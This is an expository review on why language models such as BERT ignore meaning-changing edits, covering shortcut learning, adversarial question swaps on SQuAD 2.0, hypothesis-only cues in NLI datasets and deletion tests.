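# Shortcut learning and simplicity bias as explanations of undersensitivity in language models

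## What does it mean for a language model to ignore a change of meaning?

A language model is undersensitive when an edit to its input changes the correct answer but the model still gives its old one. Researchers have offered three linked explanations. The model may rely on a few words that happened to occur with the right answers in its training data. Because it learned to use those words early, it may have learned little from the others, an effect called gradient starvation. Training may also favour simple rules over complicated ones in general, a tendency called simplicity bias. All three explanations sound plausible after a model has failed, but it is much harder to predict which edits a given model will ignore. An explanation that could do this would be much more useful.

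In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) gave the language model BERT a short passage about how the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. They then changed the question to "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?" The passage doesn't mention Oppenheimer, so this question has no answer. BERT still answered "San Mateo", with 99% probability, even though its training had included tens of thousands of unanswerable questions.

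To put this exactly, let f(x) be the model's prediction for an input x, and o(x) the correct answer, as a competent reader would give it. An edit turns x into x′. Undersensitivity means that

f(x′) = f(x) although o(x′) ≠ o(x).

Oversensitivity is the reverse fault, a changed prediction where the correct answer has stayed put:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) although o(x′) = o(x).

When each question has a single correct answer, either fault guarantees at least one mistake, because the model has given the same answer to questions whose correct answers differ, or different answers to questions whose correct answer is the same. The original prediction need not have been right. Welbl and colleagues used a stricter criterion than the definition requires, counting only edits that made BERT more confident in its original answer.

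Oversensitivity has received most of the attention, and it remains a problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that when prompts are altered, commercial frontier models lose about as much accuracy as open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download). A model can be both oversensitive and undersensitive. If its answer depends on only three words of the prompt, a harmless change to those words may flip the answer, while a serious change to the rest has no effect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that using one set of features makes a network insensitive to the others.

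The same stability that helps a model cope with noise can make it miss a change of meaning. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, on progressively altered versions of 50 programming exercises. As long as a telltale name stayed in the text, the models passed 85% of the time on average, even after heavy deletions. But when a flipped word changed the task and the name remained, they adapted in only 54% of cases. Masking the name cut pass rates by 15 to 21 percentage points, which suggests that the models relied heavily on it in both conditions.

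### Where the idea came from

Research on small edits began with images, where noise too slight for people to see may change a classifier's label. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) pointed out that text differs because changing even one word can alter what a sentence means. In their example, one sentence has Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and the other has Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. They called a model overly stable if it treats different facts like these as the same.

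They tested this less directly, by appending a distracting sentence to a passage and asking the original question again. The sentence combined altered words from the question with a fake answer. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and the true answer, fell from 75% to 36%. The correct answer stays the same while the model's answer changes, so by the definitions above the test measures oversensitivity. The diagnosis is still stability, because a model had treated a sentence about Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" as if it were about the quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII.

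Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described the general form of this problem, again with images, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a classifier that can also run backwards, turning its internal code into a picture. Part of that code determines the class scores, and the rest has no effect on the decision. They combined the first part from one picture with the rest from another. The resulting images looked like the second picture, but the network gave them exactly the same scores as the first across all 1,000 classes. They called this excessive invariance. A related attack also worked on a standard network, which can't run backwards.

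Their formal treatment also explains the oddity in Jia and Liang's test. The same wrong prediction can be oversensitivity or undersensitivity, depending on which neighbouring input it is compared with. If the neighbour has the same true class, the error is oversensitivity, because the prediction changed when it should not have. If the neighbour has the same predicted class, the error is undersensitivity, because the prediction should have changed but did not. Undersensitivity is therefore a property of a pair of inputs and can't be identified from one wrong answer alone.

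### Two tasks and a way of training

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. The first is extractive reading comprehension, in which a model receives a passage and a question and must pick out the span of the passage that answers it. The best-known dataset is SQuAD, built on Wikipedia paragraphs. In its original version, every question had an answer in the paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) observed in *Know What You Don't Know* that a model could therefore do well by choosing whichever span seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text supported the answer.

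SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 unanswerable questions, which crowdworkers wrote to look answerable, about paragraphs that contain a plausible wrong answer. Models trained on it can reply that a question has no answer. In a sample of 100 of the unanswerable questions, 21% swapped in another name, number or date, 20% used an antonym and 9% added or removed a negation. If the training questions have a similar make-up, BERT had thousands of name, number and date swaps to learn from before it was tested on the Oppenheimer example, so its undersensitivity is hard to explain by a simple lack of relevant examples.

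The other task is natural language inference, or NLI. A model takes a premise and a hypothesis and classifies the hypothesis as entailed by the premise, contradicted by it, or neutral, meaning neither. If the premise is that a man and a woman are dancing in the street, the hypothesis that two men are dancing there counts as a contradiction. NLI is useful for studying small edits because changing one word of the hypothesis often changes the correct label.

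BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is an encoder, a network that turns each word of a text into a vector that depends on the words around it. It learns either task in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the 15% of words hidden from it in books and English Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer and adjust all the network's parameters on labelled examples of the task. For NLI, the output layer scores each of the three labels. For reading comprehension, it scores each word as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer, and a span's score is the sum of its start and end scores. "No answer" is scored as a span located at a special marker in front of the text, and BERT gives a real answer only if its best span beats that score by a set threshold.

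In the San Mateo error, replacing the fort with Oppenheimer should have lowered the score of "San Mateo" relative to that of "no answer". But the gap between the two scores stayed above the threshold, so the model still answered "San Mateo".

Fine-tuning reduces cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at p = 0.98 it is 0.02. If the model can reach 0.98 using only a few words, using the rest can reduce the loss on that example by at most another 0.02. Both Jacobsen and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues name this loss as a cause of models ignoring relevant parts of their input.

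The model may instead learn a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data but fails where the data's incidental regularities no longer hold. Ordinary test sets do not expose shortcuts, because they come from the same source as the training data and share its regularities. In language, shortcuts usually rely on lexical cues, which are words or overlaps of words that correlate with a label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, cite a finding about SNLI, an early NLI dataset, in which "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples but often occur in contradictions. This pattern reflects the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences, not a logical connection between the words and the labels. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He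 and colleagues, 2022) surveys language models' reliance on such artefacts.

### Which edits have a right answer

To test whether models attend to words, researchers have deleted words, substituted others and written minimal pairs. The results are easy to conflate, but they are not equally strong evidence.

A model can keep its answer even when most of a question is deleted. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One question, about what Tesla spent Astor's money on, shrank to the single word "did". The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored an F1 of 32% on the shortened SQuAD questions, compared with 81% on the originals.

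The input "did" has no right answer, so o(x′) in the notation above is undefined. We can say that the model should have been less sure of its prediction, but not that it should have changed it. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) allows for such inputs in its formal account of robustness by including an ideal judge that rejects any input outside the task. Most models of the kind Feng and colleagues studied have no way to reject an input.

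An unchanged answer after a deletion may even be correct. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies models that recover the right answer from a damaged prompt, and notes that stored knowledge may help pretrained models do this. This makes results on current systems harder to interpret. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from MNLI, a large NLI dataset, and found that the systems that answer without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance performance. That could come from leftover cues, from having memorised the dataset or from filling in the gaps sensibly, and the two researchers needed further experiments to tell these explanations apart.

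Substitution avoids much of the difficulty because the edited text can still be a proper question. If one name replaces another, a reader can say what the new answer is or that there is none. The edits still need to be checked. Welbl and colleagues inspected samples of their successful edits and found that 84% of the name swaps were well-formed questions with a different answer or none, compared with 51% of the swaps of other kinds of word. The rest were ungrammatical, incoherent or still had the old answer.

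A robustness test that checks only whether a model's output stays the same can reward undersensitivity. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that most work on robustness in language processing simply requires f(x′) = f(x) for every substitution within some small distance, measured between numerical representations of words. "Good" and "bad" can lie close together in these representations, so a model could pass the test by ignoring the difference between a good film and a bad one.

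The most careful tests use minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ by one small edit and have different correct answers. People settle both answers in advance. Gardner and colleagues asked experts to write such edits for ten datasets without consulting a model. For example, they changed a true sentence about two chow dogs in a pair of photographs into false ones about three chow dogs or two cats. A small edit leaves most of the original's cues in place, so a model that depends on them will tend to repeat its old answer. A model earns credit for consistency only if it gets every version right. Failure is more informative than success, because no one can write out every edit on which the model might fail.

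*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the second member of the pair is needed. It starts from a question that many chatbots got wrong, which is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. "Drive" is correct because the car has to be there, but a model that always recommended driving would give the same answer. Asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card separates the two explanations. In the paper's 100 human-validated pairs, a typical edit turns a couch into a lamp, which reverses the sensible choice. Selectivity, S, is the probability of choosing an action when a fact requires it minus the probability of choosing it when the edit has removed that fact. A model that always recommends driving gets every question that requires the car right, but has S = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the items where the fact applied, but still chose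 the same kind of action in 18% of trials where it did not.

### What would count as an explanation

BERT relied on other words when it gave the San Mateo answer, but saying so doesn't explain the answer. If changing a word leaves a prediction unchanged, the prediction must depend on something else, so the same is true of every undersensitive answer. The statement becomes an explanation only when someone identifies the other words using evidence independent of the failure itself.

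Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule adapted from animal psychology, that we should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. The advice is sound, but it makes shortcut learning the default explanation, and a default that can be fitted to any failure afterwards is too easy to invoke. Explanations fall into three grades, according to how much they predict in advance.

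The weakest explanations are those that researchers find in the model after the fact. Feng and colleagues define the importance of a word as the model's confidence in its answer with the word present minus its confidence with the word removed. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" was the least important word, although the passage mentions two teams and the question cannot be answered without the team's name. Saying that the model kept its answer because "Broncos" was unimportant only repeats the measurement. Importance scores would explain more if they also held for new inputs, but they can be unstable even within one question. In another example, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important when one other word was removed.

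A more demanding kind of explanation identifies the cue from the dataset, without looking at the errors of the model under study. The researcher can count which words go with which labels, or train a hypothesis-only classifier, which sees the hypothesis of an NLI item but never the premise. Any item this classifier gets right is probably solvable from cues alone. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use such a classifier to derive testable predictions. If shortcuts explain why models stay accurate when nouns are removed, accuracy should fall least on the items the classifier solves, and that advantage should disappear once the words carrying the cue are gone. If memorisation explains it, accuracy should depend on whether the item was in the training data.

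A dataset usually contains more than one usable cue, however, and no one can tell from the data alone which of them a model will learn. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a network must tell stars from moons. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller, or position, because each kind of object always appeared in the same corners. All three rules fit the training data. A simple fully connected network learned to use position, which a convolutional network could not have done because its wiring is different.

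The strongest grade is a forecast made before training, based on the data, the architecture and the training procedure. Gradient starvation and simplicity bias could provide such forecasts, since each is a claim about which features a network will learn when several would suffice. For the Fort Caroline question, the forecast would have to specify, before anyone had fine-tuned BERT, that words such as "renamed" and "attack" would determine the answer and the name of the fort would not. It would also have to identify some edits that BERT would respond to, because a forecast that BERT ignores every edit would also correctly predict the Oppenheimer result.

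## How often do models keep an answer they should change?

How often models keep an answer they should change depends on how researchers choose the edits. Welbl and colleagues searched for edits that should have changed BERT's answer but didn't. With enough searching, they found at least one for between half and nearly all of the questions that BERT answered. Studies that make the same kind of edit to every question, without a search, have reported rates from under 3% to 94%.

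### A search for edits that BERT ignores

The attack changes only the question, using one of two kinds of swap. An entity swap replaces a name with another of the same type, such as "Italy" with "Las Vegas" in "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" A part-of-speech swap replaces a word with another of the same grammatical class, such as "patronized" with "betrayed". The replacements came from the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD 2.0's training set, which supplied an average of 5,126 names per entity type and 2,337 words per part of speech. Welbl and colleagues left out classes such as determiners because swapping them often changed little or produced broken sentences.

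For each question, the search first draws a random sample of η candidate swaps, with η between 32 and 256, and runs the model on every edited question. Let x be the original question with its passage, x′ the edited version and ŷ the model's original answer. The search looks at the change in the probability of that answer:

Δ = P(ŷ | x′) − P(ŷ | x).

An edit with Δ > 0 counts as a success and ends the search. If no candidate succeeds, a beam search keeps the five edited questions with the highest Δ, draws new candidates and makes a further swap in each. Two rounds can turn "Who was the duke in the battle of Hastings?" into "Who was the duke in the expedition of Roger?" With a limit of ρ rounds, the search needs at most 5 × ρ × η runs of the model per question, or 7,680 for six rounds of 256 candidates.

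An edit counts only if it raises the probability of the model's old answer, so one that lowers it from 98% to 90% is excluded even though the model still gives that answer. Welbl and colleagues also skipped questions for which BERT had already predicted no answer, because an edited version would probably have none either.

The attack targeted a BERT Large model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, which gave exactly the right answer to 73.0% of the evaluation questions. A single part-of-speech swap, chosen from 32 candidates, succeeded on more than 60% of questions, and larger searches raised this to 95%. Entity swaps worked less often. One swap chosen from 32 candidates succeeded on 34% of questions, and up to six swaps, with 256 candidates in each round, succeeded on 54.7%. The same large search succeeded on 34.5% of questions against RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained for longer on more text.

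Training on unanswerable questions had evidently helped. When Welbl and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the original SQuAD, which has none, the smallest entity search succeeded on 70% of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained with them. But a model trained on the original SQuAD has to pick a span of the passage even when a question has no answer, and it is not clear which span it should pick for a question about monks in Las Vegas.

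### From attackable questions to ignored edits

These rates include the invalid edits, which made up 16% of the successful entity swaps and 49% of the successful part-of-speech swaps that Welbl and colleagues inspected. Of the part-of-speech swaps, 24% were incoherent, such as "What scorer did the case go before the supreme court?", and 15% still had the old answer, as when "annual" fees became "every year" fees. If the invalid shares are the same across all the successes, the rate falls from 54.7% to about 46% for entity swaps and from 95% to about 48% for part-of-speech swaps. Most of the gap between the two kinds of swap therefore seems to come from invalid edits. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because the search stopped at the first successful edit and may have missed a valid one when the first was invalid.

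Bad edits also occur without a search. In *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023) swapped names and antonyms into SQuAD questions to produce training data. Human annotators judged 78% of the results to be unanswerable, compared with only 83% of the questions that crowdworkers had written to be unanswerable for SQuAD 2.0. One failed swap changed "Chopin's father married who?" to "Chopin's mother married who?", but the same sentence of the passage answers both questions.

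The search itself makes a bigger difference than the bad edits. Suppose that every random swap had the same small chance p of raising the old answer's probability. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each swap had an independent 1.3% chance of raising the probability of the old answer, a search of 32 swaps would succeed on 34% of questions, the rate that Welbl and colleagues found for the smallest entity search. A question could thus count as attackable even if almost 99 of every 100 swaps failed.

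The chance must vary a great deal between questions, with some vulnerable to many swaps and others to hardly any. If it were 1.3% for every question, a single round of 256 candidates would succeed on about 96% of them, but the attack on BERT succeeded on only 54.7% after up to six rounds. Given this variation, the 34% result is compatible with an average chance per swap of anywhere from 1.3% to 34%, and the top of that range would require a third of the questions to be vulnerable to every swap. BERT could keep its answer after an even larger share of random swaps, because the search did not count answers that survived with a lower probability. The attack shows that about half of the questions have a serious weak spot, but it doesn't measure how often a user would hit one by chance.

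### Rates without a search

Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable evaluation questions in SQuAD 2.0 without searching for BERT's errors, so these questions are one point of comparison. The BERT model that Welbl and colleagues attacked correctly gave no answer to 76.0% of them and answered the other 24%. This 24% is well below 54.7%, but the comparison is loose because not all of these questions are edits of answerable ones.

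Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues (2018), in *Does it care what you asked?*, edited a whole test set of SQuAD questions by replacing the verbs with antonyms or negating them. A system from before BERT kept its answer in 90.5% of cases, and its average confidence fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. They blamed the dataset, where a name or other noun usually appears in just one sentence of the passage, so a model can find the answer without comparing verbs. The 90.5% is also hard to interpret because the system had no way to reply that a question had no answer.

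In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately on five datasets, all of which included unanswerable questions. They then negated every test question, for example by changing "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader". The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave the original answer less than 3% of the time. The other four did so between 48% and 94% of the time.

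The SQuAD model probably hadn't learned what negation means, despite its low rate of kept answers. In its training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable, so the model could have learned to reply "no answer" whenever a question contained one of these words. In the other datasets, the figure was never above 48%. A shortcut can therefore make a model sensitive to an edit as well as insensitive to it, so a low rate of kept answers doesn't prove that the model understood the change.

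The size of the edit matters too. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) proposed an average-case test that replaces one half of an input, such as the premise in NLI, with the same half of a randomly chosen example. They repeat this five times per item and count how often the prediction changes. The replacement nearly always changes the correct answer, as it did in 98% of a hand-checked sample of 50 from SQuAD 2.0. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, became less attentive as they added more worked examples to its prompt, even though its accuracy rose.

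Welbl and colleagues also tried replacing whole questions with unrelated ones from a large collection, but this rarely got a model to keep its answer. Models seem to detect such a crude change more easily than a swapped name. Most of the danger is in edits that change only part of the question. In one case where a full replacement did work, BERT answered "Catholic orthodoxy" to a question about the religion of the Normans and gave the same answer, with greater confidence, to a question about proof systems in computer science.

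Newer models still keep answers they should change, even when no adversarial search is used to find the test cases. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) report that seven open-weight models did this at rates of 16% to 42% on one set of logic problems and 3% to 24% on another.

### Which questions were vulnerable

Welbl and colleagues compared the questions they could attack using entity swaps with those they could not. BERT gave its original answers to the attackable questions an average probability of 72.9%, compared with 83.8% for the rest. It answered 56.4% of the attackable questions exactly right, compared with 73.0% of all the evaluation questions. The attackable questions were also slightly longer, averaging 12.3 words and punctuation marks, compared with 11.1.

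The link with confidence may partly reflect the success criterion, which required the answer's probability to rise. An answer that starts at 99% has much less room to rise than one that starts at 60%. If the test had required only that BERT keep its answer, confident answers might have changed less often than others, because their probability can fall a long way before another answer overtakes them. The finding is therefore a poor guide to which answers BERT would keep after an ordinary edit.

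The type of question also mattered. "What" questions made up 56.4% of those that resisted attack but only 42.1% of those that did not. Welbl and colleagues suggest that this is because "what" gives little information about the kind of answer required, so a model has to use more of the question. "Where" calls for a place, and if the passage mentions only one, a model can find the answer from the word "where" alone. This explanation is plausible and fits their experiments with deliberately biased training data, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it.

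Questions containing the names of countries, cities and other political units were especially vulnerable, but the mix of entity types was otherwise much the same in both groups. Welbl and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model might have trouble telling countries apart, because older work found that their word vectors lie close together. But that work studied vectors that stay the same in every sentence, whereas BERT adjusts its vectors to the context, so it is unclear how far the explanation applies to BERT.

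BERT was usually vulnerable on the same questions as RoBERTa, but mostly to different edits. Among the questions on which RoBERTa was vulnerable, BERT was vulnerable on 90.7%, far above its overall rate of 54.7%. Yet only 17.5% of the edited questions that worked on RoBERTa also worked on BERT. Testing RoBERTa is therefore a good way to predict which questions BERT is vulnerable on, but a much worse way to predict which edits it will ignore. The overlap also suggests a common cause, but it doesn't identify one, because the models have similar designs and learned the task from the same data.

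### When the edit is in the passage

In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) kept the question fixed and edited the passage. They used templates to generate reports of imaginary football matches. In one report, Naomi Daniel curls in a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scores from 23. The question is who scored the farthest goal, and the answer is Daniel. If the report says Daniel "almost" curled in her shot, the answer becomes Collins. Other edits replaced "curled in" with phrases such as "couldn't curl in", "was prevented from curling in" or "lacked the nerve to curl in".

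The models had not trained on football reports like these, so an error might only mean that the material was unfamiliar. To rule this out, Schlegel and colleagues prepared three versions of every report: the original, the edited one, and a control from which they had removed Daniel's sentence altogether. A model that names Daniel in the original and Collins in the control can evidently handle the question and find both answers. Their score, called DICE, looks only at such cases and gives the share in which the model also gets the edited version right. If B, I and C are the sets of items that a model answers correctly in the original, edited and control versions, then

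DICE = |B ∩ I ∩ C| / |B ∩ C|.

Across 12 model configurations and four training datasets, the average score was 19%, and the best was 40%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. People answered 87% of a sample of the edited items correctly.

When the models failed on the edited version, they gave the original answer in 82% of cases. They usually answered as if the unfamiliar phrase were absent, rather than being confused by it and choosing a third player. Together, the two figures mean that the models kept an outdated answer in about two-thirds of the cases where they had shown they could find the new one. This is the clearest estimate from that period, because it involves no search for errors and the edited passage always contains a correct answer. But it comes from a narrow set of artificial reports, some of which contained two or three modifications.

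The average score was 26% for edits that used explicit negation and 14% for edits that used adverbs such as "almost". Schlegel and colleagues suggest that these adverbs usually make a finer distinction than "didn't", even though in the football reports both mean that no goal was scored.

Schlegel and colleagues also checked whether the models had never seen the adverbs in training. The expressions appeared in between 5% and 22% of the training passages, depending on the dataset. But among 647 questions whose answers lay close to one of these expressions, they found only one where the expression changed the answer. When they trained a BERT model on football reports in which the modifications did matter, it scored 98%, although regularities in the templates probably helped.

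### What deletion tests leave unclear

Feng and colleagues provided vivid evidence of undersensitivity with input reduction, the method that cut a question about Tesla down to the word "did". The shortened SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 words, and the shortened NLI hypotheses averaged 1.5. The model's prediction stays the same for every shortened input because the procedure stops before the prediction would change. Input reduction therefore measures how far an input can shrink without changing the prediction. It does not measure how often a model keeps its answer after a random deletion.

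Feng and colleagues attributed the results to overconfidence. Training rewards high confidence in the right answer on complete questions, but never teaches the model to have low confidence on fragments. As a remedy, they fine-tuned the models to spread their probability more evenly over the possible answers when given a reduced input. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions stayed about the same, and the average length of the reduced questions rose to 5.0 words. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", which makes some sense.

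Later results fit the overconfidence explanation less well. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) repeated the procedure with two pretrained models, BERT and XLNet. Other research had found that pretrained models estimate their own uncertainty better, so if overconfidence were the cause, their reduced questions should have been longer. The reduced questions were still between two and three words long on SQuAD, and BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases.

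Longpre and colleagues also tested models on questions that had been reduced using a model trained on a different dataset. The models did much better on these than on questions shortened at random to the same length, closing 46.6% of the gap to their performance on full questions. Cues peculiar to one dataset therefore didn't explain the results either, since they wouldn't help a model trained on another. The researchers concluded that the fragments may carry useful information that people don't recognise. Alternatively, different datasets may share some of the same shortcuts, a possibility this test could not rule out.

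On SQuAD, the most common reduced question was an empty one. In 40% of cases, the model gave the same answer from the passage alone. The researchers used only answerable questions, so the model always had to choose a span, and it may have had a default span for each passage. An answer that stays the same after deletion could then be that default, chosen with little influence from the question.

Deletion scores can also mislead when a model is able to decline to answer. Sen and Saffari's SQuAD 2.0 model had an F1 score of 75.6 on full questions and 49.5 when they removed every word of the question. About half of the evaluation questions are unanswerable, so a model that always replied "no answer" would score about 50. The 49.5 therefore does not show that the model barely needs the question. Sen and Saffari note that much of the score came from the unanswerable questions.

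Elazar and colleagues raise a more general problem. If a model keeps its prediction when part of the input is missing, we can't tell from that alone whether it was ignoring that part all along or just behaves oddly on an input unlike anything in its training.

A model that uses every word of a question may not need all of them to answer it. In an example from Longpre and colleagues, a question about the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema was cut to "news", and the model still answered correctly. The passage describes one news cinema, so that word may well be enough to find it. The deletion doesn't show whether the model would have noticed a conflict between the question and the passage. Changing "United Kingdom" to "France" would test that, because "news" would still point to the same cinema, which would no longer be a correct answer.

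## Which words do models rely on instead?

The simplest explanation of undersensitivity is that a few words are enough to get most of the training examples right. In SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, most hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions, because the people in the photographs are usually doing something else. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping" will be right most of the time without using the premise. Suppose the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping", and the premise changes from "A man is playing a guitar" to "A man is taking a nap". The correct label changes from contradiction to entailment, but the model still answers "contradiction" because the word it relies on is still there.

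More generally, let c(x) be the cues in an input x. If a model's prediction depends only on the cues, then

f(x′) = f(x) whenever c(x′) = c(x).

A model that relied only on shortcut cues would keep its prediction after any edit that changed the correct answer but left those cues intact. No real model relies on cues this strictly, so the explanation needs evidence both that the data contain cues strong enough to determine many labels and that trained models depend on them so heavily that they neglect the rest of the input.

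### Cues in the training data

One way to look for cues is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it ought to do little better than always choosing the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used a classifier that considers only which words and pairs of neighbouring words appear in the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

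For each premise, a crowdworker had to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers seem to have used a few tricks to save time. They replaced "dog" with "animal" to write something true, added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" to write something uncertain, and used "nobody" or "sleeping" to write something false. "Cat" probably became associated with contradiction because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example of a true hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most closely associated with entailment.

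Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six of them. They also calculated how often each word w went with a label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w).

In one set of SNLI examples, "sleeping" occurred 108 times, and the label was contradiction in 88% of those cases. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in contradictions.

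A hypothesis-only classifier can also succeed without telltale words. In a dataset about paraphrases, Poliak and colleagues' classifier seems to have detected bad grammar. Among the sampled hypotheses that it labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed. In another dataset it could use general knowledge, such as the fact that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Its success shows that the premise is often unnecessary, but doesn't show which property of the hypothesis the classifier used instead.

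A hypothesis-only classifier can also miss cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, which revealed the label only when combined. A model given both sentences could therefore label every item correctly without understanding either, while a hypothesis-only classifier could not use the code.

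The real SNLI has a similar problem. Adding the last noun of the premise to the input of a hypothesis-only BERT raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. In one example, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the added noun was "camera". A person wouldn't infer a contradiction from this, but in similar training examples children were smiling at the camera.

Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which may mean that language models share writing habits.

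### Measuring the strength of a cue

Percentages can mislead because a rare word may appear with one label by chance. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a statistical test for this. They assume that no single word should reveal the answer in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic.

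Suppose that a word occurs n times. Let p̂ be the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ the share we would expect if the word carried no information. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

SNLI has three labels in roughly equal numbers, so p₀ = 1/3. If a word appears in 400 hypotheses and half of them are contradictions, then

z = (0.5 − 0.333) / √(0.222/400) ≈ 7.1.

By chance, we would expect about 133 contradictions, with a standard deviation of about 9. The actual number, 200, is about seven standard deviations higher.

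Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, so they needed a strict threshold, about z = 5, to avoid flagging some by chance. The word in the example easily exceeds it. A word that occurred only ten times, always in contradictions, would have a z of about 4.5 and fall just short. Gururangan and colleagues had instead ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares p̂ with the label's overall share. Without a correction for rare words, that measure would rank the ten-occurrence word well above the example word.

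The z-statistic picks out common words with a modest bias as well as rare words with an extreme one. The two words most strongly associated with neutral hypotheses were "for" and "to", which fits the crowdworkers' habit of adding a purpose.

A high z doesn't always indicate a useful cue, however. A word that appeared in 40,000 hypotheses, 35% of them contradictions, would also have a z of 7.1, but a model that relied on it would be right only slightly more often than one that guessed. We need to know p̂ and n separately to judge whether a model could predict many labels from a word.

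### From cues in the data to cues in use

To test whether models use the cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. Three leading models of the time, which saw both sentences, scored 92% to 93% on SNLI's easy items and 69% to 73% on its hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues.

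The gap is large, but a model that always followed the hypothesis-only classifier would have got every hard item wrong, so scores of around 70% mean the models used other information on most of them. Some of that information may have come from cues the classifier missed, such as the "camera" in Feng and colleagues' example.

Gardner and colleagues tested the influence of individual words by putting a single word in the premise or the hypothesis and leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. A model fine-tuned on SNLI gave the label a higher average probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.

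The model had evidently learned the cues. But a one-word sentence is an unusual input, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat the same words differently in context. An average shift of 8 to 15 points would also often be too small to determine the answer, so the result doesn't show that the model would ignore the rest of a normal sentence.

The more direct approach is to change a cue, or the text around it, and see how the model responds. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of the agent's work but leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. In NLI, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) found that RoBERTa usually responded to edited premises even when the hypothesis contained strong cues (*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context,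 but they don't*).

### Same words, different order

The best early evidence that models depend on a cue concerns word overlap between two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models predict entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". But it also predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis, which is wrong because the roles are reversed.

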